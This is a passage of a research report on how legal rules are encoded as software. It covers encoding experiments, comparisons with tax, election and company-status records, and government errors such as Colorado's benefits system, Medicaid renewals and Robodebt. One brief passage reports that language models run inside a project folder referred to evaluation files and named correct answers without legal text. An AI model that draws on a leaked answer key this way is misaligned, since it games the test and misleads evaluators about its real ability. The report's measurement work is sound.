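if owes_child_support:
    advice = "Bankruptcy will not cancel your child support debt."
elif has_student_loan:
    advice = "Bankruptcy may cancel your loan if repaying it is an undue hardship."
```

Python checks the `elif` line only if the first condition is false, so a parent with both debts is never told that the loan might be cancelled. Changing `elif` to `if` does not help, because the second message then replaces the first. The program has to collect the messages and show them all, as one of the two successful tools did. A tester who enters one kind of debt at a time will see only correct answers.

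One of the nine teams without a law student built a successful tool, and so did one of the six teams with one. Escher and colleagues conclude that including a legal expert did not lower the error rate. That conclusion is too strong for so few teams, since one more success among the mixed teams would have doubled their success rate from 17% to 33%. The session recordings are more informative because they show where the law students' knowledge was lost.

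The law students made no false statements when they discussed the law directly. But most of them gave it to the programmers as an outline or flowchart, which often omitted what should happen after a "yes". The programmers filled the gaps themselves and then treated the outline as final. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool skipped a question. The programmer answered that any problem must be in the questions, and they left the tool as it was. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the successful mixed team, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each program file did, and ended up writing the instructions in a form close to code.

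Most courts judge undue hardship by a three-part test, one part of which is whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. None of the nine teams without a law student used the test, although three had come across it online. Six of the nine asked the user whether repayment would be an undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers, and one left out the exception, so no student loan could ever qualify for discharge. Asking the user is arguably not a mistranslation, since it leaves the question open, but few debtors can answer that question.

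Five of the six law students recognized the problem and made the courts' tests more precise, which also made them harsher. Many replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. The sixth student had the tool refer users to a lawyer. Escher and colleagues suggest that turning vague standards into code may systematically remove leniency. Their experiment is consistent with this, but it tested only one phrase from one statute.

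### How confident the encoders were

After the session, Escher and colleagues asked the participants whether they would put their tool on a public legal advice website. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students said yes. They then asked whether court clerks without legal training should use the tool to decide cases, with its output as the official outcome. Fifteen computer scientists agreed, but no law students did.

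Sixteen of the computer scientists had worked on a tool with a structural error, and at least 13 of those 16 would have let it decide cases. Many had found the task easy. They spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 for the law students. They also tended to see possible faults as software bugs that testing would remove. Such testing only confirms that a program does what its programmer intended, so it would not have corrected a misunderstanding of the statute.

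Two computer scientists discussed the law at length with their partners, and both refused to let their tools decide cases. One of them was on the successful mixed team. This suggests that learning some law reduces overconfidence, although the evidence comes from only two people.

The programmers in the speeding experiment were much warier. According to Robohub, when the researchers asked them whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself. Their answers are not directly comparable with those about the bankruptcy tools, because a programmer can believe that a ticket count is accurate and still not want to pay the fines, while the bankruptcy participants were thinking about other people's debts.

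### Why one experiment found an error rate of 6%

In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) had participants encode Italian civil and criminal law in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties that allows exceptions and underlies Turnip. They report an average error rate of 6% and describe legal coding as "a reliable process".

Much of the low rate is due to the procedure. The researchers recruited 30 people, 23 of them jurists, taught them the logic in a workshop and gave them a trial task. They kept only the 14 who completed it accurately. Each of the 14 encoded seven texts of 673 to 2,344 characters, then exchanged code with other participants and corrected it. The researchers looked for errors only after this, by running the encodings on scenarios, which are short stories with a legal outcome. In the bankruptcy experiment,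 by contrast, nobody had to pass a test first, and no outsider reviewed the tools before the researchers graded them.

The participants also translated the scenarios into facts that the software could use. Cristani and colleagues acknowledge that the same people encoded both the laws and the scenarios, and that the error rate would probably have been higher otherwise. But they also write, in describing their method, that nobody encoded scenarios for their own texts. Either way, whoever encoded a scenario could see the encoded law and choose facts to fit it.

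The two studies also count errors differently. Escher and colleagues counted a tool as wrong if it failed for any combination of debts, whereas the 6% is a failure rate per scenario. If each encoding faced six scenarios and had an independent 6% chance of failing each one, about 31% of the encodings would fail at least once.

Passing the scenarios doesn't make an encoding faithful either. Article 575 of the Italian Criminal Code punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison. Cristani and colleagues print one participant's version:

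```
⇒ O ∼death ⊗ basic_punishment
basic_punishement ⇒ imprisonment := 21years
```

In the first line, O marks a duty, here not to cause a death, and ⊗ introduces the consequence of violating it. The second line fixes the sentence at 21 years, although the statute makes that the minimum. This change does not show up in the published scenario, in which Mario poisons his abusive brother with arsenic, because poisoning carries a life sentence under a separate rule. The two lines also spell the punishment's name differently. If the participant's file has the same mismatch, software that matches names exactly would not connect the two lines, and an ordinary homicide would lead to no prison term.

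Even the correct outcome of the arsenic case was in dispute. An earlier version of the study, *Explainability by design* (2025), reports that one participant saw the brother's years of abuse as provocation, a mitigating circumstance that might offset the poisoning but probably not the premeditation. The later version omits this disagreement.

Good tests also take a lot of time to write. The participants needed about four seconds per character, or two hours per page. Cristani and colleagues estimate that, at that speed, encoding the whole Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours, and encoding enough scenarios to test it would take another 1,455.

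The four experiments show that people who start from the same text often write programs that behave differently, even when the text is a speed limit. They cannot show how often legal programs in daily use are wrong. A tax authority can employ specialists, test for months and correct its program when people complain, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to projects with large budgets and long schedules. The Italian study is the only one in which participants corrected one another's code before the errors were counted, but it doesn't show how much this review helped because it gives no earlier error rate.

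## Legal programs compared with official results

Comparing a program's output with an official result, such as a tax bill or a list of elected candidates, can reveal even a mistake that every encoder makes.

The best-known early legal program showed that a statute could run on a computer. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language whose programs are made of rules like "this holds if those conditions hold". According to Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, Sergot's team first drew the act as a diagram of "ands" and "ors" and wrote the program from that. The provision on abandoned infants caused difficulty because a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as a citizen unless someone shows otherwise, which calls for default logic. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, notes that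 languages like Prolog can express such exceptions only awkwardly, which is one reason researchers have since designed languages for law.

### The French income tax on a new compiler

France calculates income tax with a program that the tax authority wrote in M, its own language from 1990. The 2018 version has 92,000 lines. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) built Mlang to replace the compiler, which turns M code into a program a computer can run. They used the authority's existing rules and worked out what each line of M does, rather than encoding the tax code again themselves.

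This took more than a year because M has unusual conventions. A box the taxpayer leaves blank has the value "undefined". Adding zero to it gives 0, but multiplying it by a number leaves it undefined. M rounds a positive number by adding 0.50005 and dropping the decimals, so 100.49996 becomes 101, whereas ordinary rounding gives 100. Another 35,000 lines of the system, written in C, were secret. The team first tried hand-made cases on the authority's public tax simulator. Later, the authority let them read its compiler's source code at its offices.

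Lawyers write the authority's test cases by hand. Merigoux and colleagues had 476 cases that M's own checks did not reject, and Mlang gave the official result for all of them. If these were a random sample of tax returns, a perfect score would rule out error rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But lawyers chose the cases, which cover a limited range of households, and the team did not get the authority's tests for tax adjusted after an audit. To reach more of the code, the team used a tool that varies the inputs to find new behaviour. It produced about 30,000 cases, which they reduced to 275, and these exposed a few bugs in Mlang itself.

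The perfect score is good evidence that Mlang runs the authority's rules as the old compiler did, but much weaker evidence that those rules match the tax code. If an official misread an article when writing a line of M, the code from both compilers would compute the same wrong tax. The lawyers' expected results could expose such a misreading only in situations the lawyers thought of. The project's code page, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, disclaims any legal guarantee that the generated code is correct.

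### Catala and a rule missing from the official simulator

A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with the code for each paragraph directly after it, so a lawyer and a programmer can check the two side by side.

Merigoux and colleagues demonstrate this with section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their main home do not pay tax on the gain if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the tax-free gain at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples. Slightly simplified, the code for the two caps is:

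```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

When the program needs the cap, it checks the exceptions. If exactly one applies, the program uses it, and if none applies, it uses the general definition. If two definitions apply and the code does not rank them, the program stops with an error.

Suppose a qualifying couple makes a gain of $400,000. With the code above, the whole gain is tax-free. If the coder forgets the word `exception`, both caps apply and the program stops with an error. An ordinary program might have used the first cap and taxed $150,000 of the gain. Catala therefore exposes some differences between the law and the code that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it cannot detect an exception that the coder never wrote.

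For a larger test, Merigoux and colleagues encoded the rules for French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their program has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They ran some test cases through it and the government's online simulator, and the results matched. They could not compare the results for children in the custody of social services because the simulator did not cover that situation.

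They then read the source code of the official simulator, which belongs to OpenFisca, an open-source project that encodes tax and benefit rules, and found that a rule was missing. The law exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap, but OpenFisca applied the cap to them. The new encoding handled these families correctly, and OpenFisca has since corrected its error. The matching results had not revealed the error, presumably because no test case described a well-off family with one child overseas. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that legal analysis and interviews also revealed coders' choices in French housing benefits.

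### An electoral law that leaves out the order of steps

*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) studies a rule in the law for electing Italy's Chamber of Deputies. Every word of the rule is clear, but the order of its steps is not. Of the 400 deputies, 245 win their seats by proportional representation in 27 constituencies. The law first fixes how many of these seats each party or coalition gets nationally, then distributes them among the constituencies.

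A party's share of the seats in a constituency is rarely a whole number. The party gets the whole part, and the seats left over go to the parties with the largest decimal parts. A party that has already reached its national total gets no leftover seats. But whether it has reached that total depends on which seats officials have handed out so far, and the law does not specify the order in which they hand them out.

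An invented example has two parties and two constituencies with three seats each. In the North, Red's votes are worth 1.6 seats and Blue's 1.4. In the South, Red's are worth 1.7 and Blue's 1.3. Nationally, Red's votes are worth 3.3 seats and Blue's 2.7, so each party is entitled to three.

Under a *sequential* reading, officials finish one constituency before they start the next. If they begin in the North, each party gets one seat there and Red takes the leftover seat with its decimal part of 0.6. In the South, Red's whole seat brings it to its total of three, so the leftover seat goes to Blue. If officials begin in the South, Red takes the leftover seat there and Blue takes the one in the North.

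In practice, officials first hand out the whole seats everywhere and check once which parties have reached their totals. In the example neither has, so Red gets both leftover seats and ends up with four. Under the law's procedure for such surpluses, Red gives up the leftover seat it won with its smallest decimal part, which is the one in the North.

| Procedure | Seats in the North | Seats in the South |
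|---|---|---|
| Sequential, North first | Red 2, Blue 1 | Red 1, Blue 2 |
| Sequential, South first | Red 1, Blue 2 | Red 2, Blue 1 |
| Official practice | Red 1, Blue 2 | Red 2, Blue 1 |

Each party always gets three seats, but different candidates win them.

Coppola wrote a program for the whole procedure and ran it on the votes of the 2022 election. Under the officials' reading of the rules, the program's winner matched the official record for 389 of the 391 seats it modelled. It matched all 146 single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 243 of the 245 proportional seats, which were harder.

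The two mismatches may not be errors in the program. The Chamber's Committee on Elections opened formal investigations into both seats in July 2025. In Tuscany, the official minutes give two different sets of values for the deciding percentages. In Puglia, the outcome depended on a very small difference between two decimal parts, and the committee found errors in the vote counts.

Coppola then switched to the sequential reading and changed nothing else. With the constituencies in the order of the official worksheets, four deputies lost their seats to four other candidates. The change began with a leftover seat in Sardinia. The Five Star Movement had a decimal part of 0.68 there, but it had already passed its national total, so the seat went to the centre-left coalition, which had a decimal part of 0.006. This filled the centre-left's national total, so in the next constituency, Trentino-Alto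 Adige, it lost a seat to the centre-right, even though its decimal part was 0.86 and the centre-right's was 0.01. Diego Binelli of the League would have entered parliament instead of Sara Ferrari of the Democratic Party.

Reversing the order of the constituencies under the sequential reading replaced six deputies. In 1,000 random orders, the program produced 560 different outcomes, and only 74 of the orders gave the same parliament as official practice. In 292 orders, one or two seats remained empty because no party was entitled to them, and in 89 the party totals changed. Coppola does not treat these counts as probabilities, since real officials would follow some conventional order. Official practice gives the same parliament in every order if there are no ties.

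A third reading assigns all the whole seats first, then goes through the constituencies in order to assign the remaining ones. It left two seats unassigned even when it followed the worksheets' order. A 1993 law prescribed this method, and seats also went unassigned in the elections of 1994, 1996 and 2001.

A court might reject the sequential reading because the outcome depends on an arbitrary order, or because it makes less sense of the procedure for surpluses. Coppola accepts that lawyers might find only the official reading admissible, and claims just that the statute's wording does not determine the calculation. Official manuals and past practice determine it, so a coder who had only the statute could not have known which procedure to write.

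The coder also could not have confirmed the reading by checking that the program matched most of the official results. By Coppola's figures, a program with the sequential reading would still have matched 385 of the 391 seats, or 98.5%. The coder might easily have blamed the six mismatches on the data, which differ slightly from the certified counts.

### What Korean firms reported about their own status

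Bae compared a legal program with records from nine years during which the law changed. In South Korea, small and medium enterprises (SMEs) have advantages in tax, public procurement and finance. Until 2015, SME status depended on staff numbers and capital. Since then, a firm's three-year average revenue has had to stay below a ceiling for its industry. In the years Bae studied, a firm that exceeded the ceiling normally kept its status for a three-year grace period. A 2024 amendment extended this period to five years.

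An addendum to the amendment that introduced the new tests let firms keep their SME status until 31 March 2018 if they had qualified under the old tests. Korean addenda appear at the end of a decree and do not change its articles, so a coder who reads only the definition of an SME and the table of ceilings will miss this provision.

Listed firms state in their annual reports whether they are small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Bae wrote a program for the main rules on SME status and compared its results with 10,901 of these statements, made by 1,677 firms for fiscal years 2015 to 2023. About 66% of the statements claimed SME status, so a program that always answered "yes" would agree with that share of them.

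| Rules in the program | Agreement, all years | Agreement, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings and grace period | 87.8% | 83–86% |
| Addendum added | 88.9% | 89–90% |
| Limit of one grace period per firm added | 89.1% | 89–90% |

Together, the two added rules raised agreement by about 5 percentage points in the years when the addendum applied, but by only 1.3 points over the whole period. A tester who checked only the overall figure could easily overlook a missing provision that had decided hundreds of cases.

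Most of the remaining 11% seems to come from missing facts rather than misread law, so it is not the program's error rate. Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements and, after weighting them, attributed about 32% to rules on independence from larger groups, which the program leaves out. Another 27% were probably firms that had used up their grace period before the data began. These shares are rough because Bae classified the sample alone and without ownership records.

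The statements also provide evidence on a disputed sentence in paragraph 2 of the addendum, which says that the firms it protects "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the article on the grace period. A firm that is still above its ceiling when the protection ends gets three years of grace if paragraph 2 applies only during the protection, but loses its status the next day if paragraph 2 applies permanently.

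The two readings give different results for 189 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm's report for one year). The firms' statements fit immediate loss in 130 of them and further grace in 59. The 130 are more persuasive because firms have little reason to disclaim a valuable status. Nine firms claimed SME status in all three disputed years, but eight of them repeated the previous years' sentence word for word, which looks more like habit than a legal judgment. No court or ministry has decided the question, but a practising lawyer whom Bae consulted also favoured immediate loss.

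Still, the 189 cases come from only 78 firms. The split was nearly even, 104 to 113, until an audit found mistakes in the software that extracted the statements from the reports. About 2% of the extracted statements were wrong, but many of the mistakes concerned the firms this question depends on.

Bae also used the statements to choose between two possible starting dates for the ordinary grace period. The chosen date raised agreement from 87.3% to 89.1%, so the final figure partly reflects fitting the program to the records. Bae then repeated the choice using half of the firms and tested it on the other half, where agreement was 89.2% with the chosen date and 86.8% with the other. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from quirks of particular firms, but the firms could still share a misunderstanding of the law.

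### Why an encoder's own answer key hides misreadings

Most tests of legal programs compare the program's output with answers that someone worked out by reading the law, rather than with outside records. If the same person also wrote the program, or if the program's author misread the law in the same way, the test cannot detect the misreading.

Suppose an encoder's reading gives the right status for 89 out of 100 firms, and the encoder bases the answer key on that reading. A program that copies the reading would score 100% against the key, while a program that is right about every firm would score only 89%, so the encoder would prefer the less accurate program.

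Bae measured this effect by having language models write the SME rules as Python functions. The models received different selections of the law, and Bae graded their programs twice, against Bae's own program and against the firms' statements. The results for the main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, were:

| Law given to the model | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with firms' statements |
|---|---|---|
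| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Three main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Fuller selection, including addenda | 98.9% | 89.0% |

The fuller selection appears to do 2.1 percentage points better than the three main provisions when measured against Bae's program. Its advantage is 0.6 points when measured against the firms' statements.

Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable because Bae's own program sometimes disagrees with the statements. Suppose the fuller selection brings a model's program into line with Bae's in 100 more cases, and Bae's program agrees with the statements in 89 of them and disagrees in 11. The model's program then gains 89 matches with the statements and loses 11, a net gain of 78, so the advantage should shrink to 78%. It shrank to between 28% and 60%, depending on which selection Bae compared with the fuller one. The fuller selection seems to have helped the model reproduce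 Bae's reading partly in cases where that reading conflicts with the statements.

The advantage also shrank for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but not for GPT-OSS 120B. Bae calls this analysis exploratory because Bae set the 78% benchmark after looking at some of the results. In the comparison Bae planned in advance, no selection of the law was better across all four models.

The outside records did confirm one large benefit of the fuller selection of provisions. For firms that the addendum protected, Opus's programs agreed with the fiscal year 2015 statements in 93.5% of cases when Opus had received the fuller selection, and in 34.8% when it had received only the three main provisions. Without the addendum, the programs applied the new ceilings to firms that the law still protected.

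Gemini often reached the right results without seeing the addendum. The input for each firm included its status before 2015, and many of Gemini's programs used this to start an ordinary grace period. This grace period gives the same results as the addendum until 2017 but can give different ones afterwards. When Bae removed that status from the input, the agreement between Gemini's programs and Bae's on the protected firms fell from 85% to 48%. Comparing programs with even an independent answer key cannot reveal that they apply the wrong rule if the key covers only years in which the wrong rule and the right one give the same result.

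The encoder must also have no access to the answer key. Bae first ran Gemini inside the project's folder, and 33 of the 78 logs mentioned evaluation files. When given no legal text, the model still named the correct revenue ceiling every time in that round, compared with 60% of cases when it ran in a separate folder. Bae discarded the first round.

### When official results depart from the law

An independent answer key can be wrong. OpenFisca's missing rule is one example, and Bae found other errors in TAXSIM, a US tax calculator that researchers use widely. Bae had models write programs for federal income tax and compared the programs' results with TAXSIM's on 2,000 invented tax returns.

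Until 2017, the statute reduced the personal exemptions of people with high incomes by 2 percentage points for every $2,500 above a threshold, counting any part of $2,500 as a full step. TAXSIM reduces the exemptions smoothly. On the returns in this income range, programs that followed the statute's steps differed from TAXSIM by $2 to $52, so an exact comparison counted their correct results as errors.

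The version of TAXSIM that Bae used was much further off for 2023, because it combined figures from 2022 and 2023. It overstated the tax of a 66-year-old with wages of $589,370 by about $2,640. Bae noticed the error only because the programs disagreed with the calculator, and dropped 2023 from the test.

Official decisions can also differ from a program's results because the law calls for judgment. German hospitals need a minimum number of cases per year to perform certain procedures. A hospital below the minimum may still continue if it forecasts enough cases, unless the health insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about the forecast. Bae compared 7,845 decisions with the results of a program that applied the minimum and the written exceptions. The program matched 89.8% of them. A program that let every hospital continue, regardless of its case numbers, would have matched 91.7%, because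 the insurers had allowed most hospitals below the minimum to continue.

In one case from the Italian results, official practice conflicts with the wording of the law. To distribute seats within a constituency, the law requires officials to add up the votes "of all the lists", but the official worksheets count only the lists that qualified for seats. For the Five Star Movement in one Lombardy district, the worksheet method gives a decimal part of 0.341, whereas the literal wording gives 0.305. Coppola found the difference by comparing the program with the official minutes, and changed the program to follow the officials. It then reproduced the election better, but the change made it a more faithful translation only if the officials were entitled to read "all the lists" as they did.

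## Translation errors found in government systems

Errors in deployed government systems are often found only after people have lost money or medical cover. The cases below have different causes: a misread rule, an unrecorded choice, a deliberate simplification, and a law that changed after it was encoded.

### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

The Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) works out who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and other benefits. Danielle Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. Citron found them in the state's own release notes, which list each correction, and compared a number of them with the law:

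| Benefit | What the law required | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | No such income or asset limits for patients with breast or cervical cancer | Refused patients above the limits |
| Medicaid | Cover for eligible pregnant women | Refused women "not in an approved facility" |
| Food stamps | A drug conviction disqualifies only if the court found misuse of food stamps | Cut off people with past drug problems |
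| Food stamps | Phone bills count as an expense | Ignored phone bills |
| Food stamps | Students must work at least 20 hours a week | Paid students who worked less |

Misreading seems to explain many of these errors. A 2005 review by the consultancy Deloitte counted 175 defects in the Medicaid rules alone in Colorado's system, and blamed them partly on programmers who misinterpreted policy. The contractor, EDS, did not test the rules for such mistakes, and Colorado piloted the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it statewide.

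County caseworkers reviewed the system's decisions before issuing them, but this did not stop the errors. Citron attributes this to people's tendency to trust a computer's answer. Some workers did notice errors and entered fictitious data to get the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. A newspaper reported the error in the cancer rule in May 2005, but the state did not correct it until March 2007.

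The number of people affected is uncertain. Citron describes hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and cites a press report of up to 11,000 errors a month. That would be about 340,000 errors over 31 months, but only if every month had reached the maximum.

Colorado's auditor found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. These figures may include data-entry errors, such as a caseworker typing in the wrong income, so they don't measure the rate of translation errors. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that Colorado's county workers have had to copy data by hand between interfaces and go through as many as 80 screens for one moderately complex application. The state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps, but that total doesn't distinguish coding errors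 from data errors either.

### Medicaid renewals by household

States have to check regularly whether people on Medicaid still qualify. They begin with data they already hold, such as wage records. If the data show that an individual is eligible, the state must renew that individual's cover without asking for anything. Otherwise it sends a form. In 2023 many states' computers applied this test to whole households. In simplified Python, the difference is:

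```
# What the regulation requires
for person in household:
    if data_show_eligible(person):
        renew(person)
    else:
        send_form(person)

# What some systems did
if all(data_show_eligible(person) for person in household):
    renew_everyone(household)
else:
    send_form_to(household)
```

For example, a mother's pay might rise above the limit for adults while her two children are still well below the higher limit for children. Under the regulation, the children get another year of cover and the mother gets a form. Under the second version, the household gets a form, and all three lose their cover if nobody returns it. The two versions give the same result for anyone who lives alone, so testing only those applicants would not reveal the difference.

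The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, warned states about the problem on 30 August 2023. States had resumed removing people from Medicaid that spring, after a three-year pandemic freeze, according to PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people after computer errors* (2023). The wrong test had therefore been removing people for up to about five months before the warning. Some systems may have contained it for longer without effect, because the freeze prevented removals.

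On 21 September CMS announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain their cover. According to Becker's *HHS*, a news report based on CMS documents, 30 states had reported problems, and Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that the error had affected more than 100,000 people. The total was incomplete, because Georgia had admitted the error but was still working out its extent, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (2023) notes. Texas was not in the total, because it was barely renewing anyone automatically. Half a million people is about 0.5% of the 94 million enrolled in April 2023, but a larger share of those whose renewals had come up by September.

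This is strong evidence of a translation error because the rule is clear. *Breaking News CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023), an earlier post from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, finds "no regulatory basis" for renewal by household, although states are allowed to give all members of a household the same renewal date. The CMS figures are consistent with a programmer misreading that permission, but also with somebody choosing the household as a convenient unit.

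### Two paydays in one month

A computer calculates Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, once a month. Each claimant's monthly assessment period begins on the day of the month when they first became entitled. Regulation 54 bases a claimant's earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period". This causes trouble for people paid close to the start of their assessment period. When their payday falls on a weekend, the employer usually pays early, and the computer counts two wages in one period and none in the next.

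In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal decided a case brought by four working mothers. One of them, Danielle Johnson, earned £472 a month serving school dinners. Her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. In 2018, a claimant with those periods and a contractual payday on the last day of the month would have been paid twice in each of three periods and not at all in four others.

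The mothers did not get all the money back in the months without pay. In 2018 the first £192 of such a parent's monthly earnings did not affect the benefit, and the system deducted 63% of the rest. This "work allowance" is worth nothing in a month without wages, and claimants cannot carry it over. With Johnson's pay, the deductions would be:

| Wages counted | First period | Second period | Total |
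|---|---|---|---|
| One in each period | £176.40 | £176.40 | £352.80 |
| Two, then none | £473.76 | £0 | £473.76 |

Each shift therefore cost about £121. Four in a year would cost £484, close to the £500 that Johnson told the court she was losing. Another claimant, Erin Barrett, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and relied on a food bank. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants.

The judges disagreed about whether anyone had misread the rule. The Divisional Court, which heard the case first, held in 2019 that the department had misread it. It reasoned that income "based on" the amounts received need not equal those amounts, so the department should count a wage in the month it belongs to. The judges raised this argument at the hearing; the claimants had not made it.

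The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in June 2020. It explained the words "based on" as allowing for specific adjustments that other regulations require, such as leaving out expenses. It also gave weight to the regulations' purpose of letting a computer calculate awards without an official judging which month each payment belonged to. The program had therefore followed the regulation, but the court held that it was irrational for the department not to add an exception for shifting paydays.

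The final ruling placed the fault in the rule, so this case is poor evidence of translation error. Had the Divisional Court's ruling stood, the same code would count as a misreading of the rule that ran for years. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers attributes the problem to the design of the computer system. This is compatible with the final ruling, because the regulation was itself written to suit automation.

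The case is better evidence of an unrecorded choice. Lady Justice Rose read the department's papers from the design of the benefit and found no evidence that anyone had raised the problem with the minister. One official seemed to assume that employers would report the contractual payday even when they paid early, as the tax authority's guidance told them to. If employers had done so, people with a contractual payday on the last day of the month would not have had this problem. The department said that an automatic solution would mean rebuilding the calculator, at a cost of at least £7.35 million, but Rose did not accept that the program could not be modified. In October 2020, the government put forward regulations that let it move a wage to a different assessment period, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

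The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity whose solicitor acted for three of the mothers, later looked for other places where Universal Credit's software departs from the law. Its report *You Reap What You Code* (2023) points out that the regulations let some people, such as prisoners about to be released, claim up to a month in advance, but the online system gives them no way to do so.

### A vote count and a housing benefit

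In the 2012 council elections in New South Wales, voters ranked the candidates, and a program passed on any votes a candidate had beyond the number needed to win. It chose the ballots to pass on at random, so a close count could end differently each time. Andrew Conway, Michelle Blom, Lee Naish and Vanessa Teague wrote their own counting program and compared the results. In *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (2017), they report an error in the official software that affected Rina Mercuri, who narrowly missed a seat on Griffith's council. They calculate that the error reduced her chance of winning from 91% to about 10%.

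The electoral commission's specification described the count both in prose and in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and the two disagreed. A lawyer could approve the prose while a programmer followed the pseudocode without noticing the conflict, so the program would not match the rules the lawyer had approved. The commission corrected its software after the researchers reported the error. The researchers then examined the 2016 elections and found two more errors.

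This is a translation error in the strict sense, because the law prescribes how to count. The people affected could hardly have found it. Mercuri could see the final result, but only a second complete count could show that the odds had been wrong.

In *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023), Denis Merigoux, Marie Alauzen and Lilya Slimani looked for unnoticed choices in the program that calculates French housing benefits. They used legal analysis and interviews, and also encoded the rules in Catala, which made them decide questions that the original programmers must also have decided, often without leaving a trace that a lawyer could find. Such a choice is an error only if the law settles the question, so the study is good evidence that programmers make policy unnoticed but weaker evidence that the program paid anyone the wrong amount.

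### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is much larger than the other cases, but it is poor evidence of translation error. Under Australian law, unemployment benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government averaged the income in people's tax records over the fortnights it covered, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). If the average exceeded the income a person had reported, and the person did not explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

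Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. They correctly report no income and receive $7,800. Averaging their earnings over the year gives an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $175. The computer calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,525, although the person owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income is steady, and many people who need benefits have irregular work.

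The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The debts had no proper legal basis, but not all of the amounts were wrong. When officials recalculated some of the debts from other evidence, they found that the person owed at least as much as the government had taken.

The government promised to refund the money and paid a further A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved up to A$475 million in additional compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

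Averaging was a deliberate simplification, and officials had been warned that it might be unlawful. The 2026 judgment quotes the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services pointed out that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 two ministers received a memo saying that the plan would need new legislation. But by March the Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

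The software in this case did what its designers wanted, and no programmer had misunderstood the statute. Checking the code against the design would have found no mismatch. Checking it against the statute would have exposed the problem, but the department's lawyers had already done such a check.

How much individual officials knew remains disputed. In 2021, the judge saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. After the inquiry released thousands of documents, the claimants added an allegation that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care. The case settled, so no court has ruled on that allegation.

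### Programs that the law leaves behind

A translation becomes unfaithful if the law changes and nobody updates the program. Citron reports that agencies routinely fall behind on these updates. Colorado's programmers, for example, were late in entering cost-of-living adjustments to benefits.

In a more recent Australian case, the law required the government to cancel a jobseeker's payments in certain circumstances until 2022, when an amendment gave officials a choice. The automated process, which had been lawful before the amendment, went on cancelling payments without anyone considering whether to do so. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that 964 people had lost their payments this way before cancellations stopped in July 2024. The amendment required adding a step where a person makes a decision, not just replacing a number, as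 an updated rate does.

### How the errors came to light

| Case | Likely cause | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Mostly misreading | Claimants, caseworkers and the press; outside reviewers; state programmers |
| Medicaid renewals | Misreading or simplification | Federal regulator |
| Universal Credit | A consequence nobody considered | Claimants, through the courts |
| New South Wales | Contradictory specification | Researchers with their own program |
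| French housing benefits | Unrecorded choices | Researchers who encoded the law again |
| Robodebt | Deliberate simplification | Government lawyers, then tribunals, an academic and a class action |
| Australian cancellations | Later change in law | Ombudsman's investigation |

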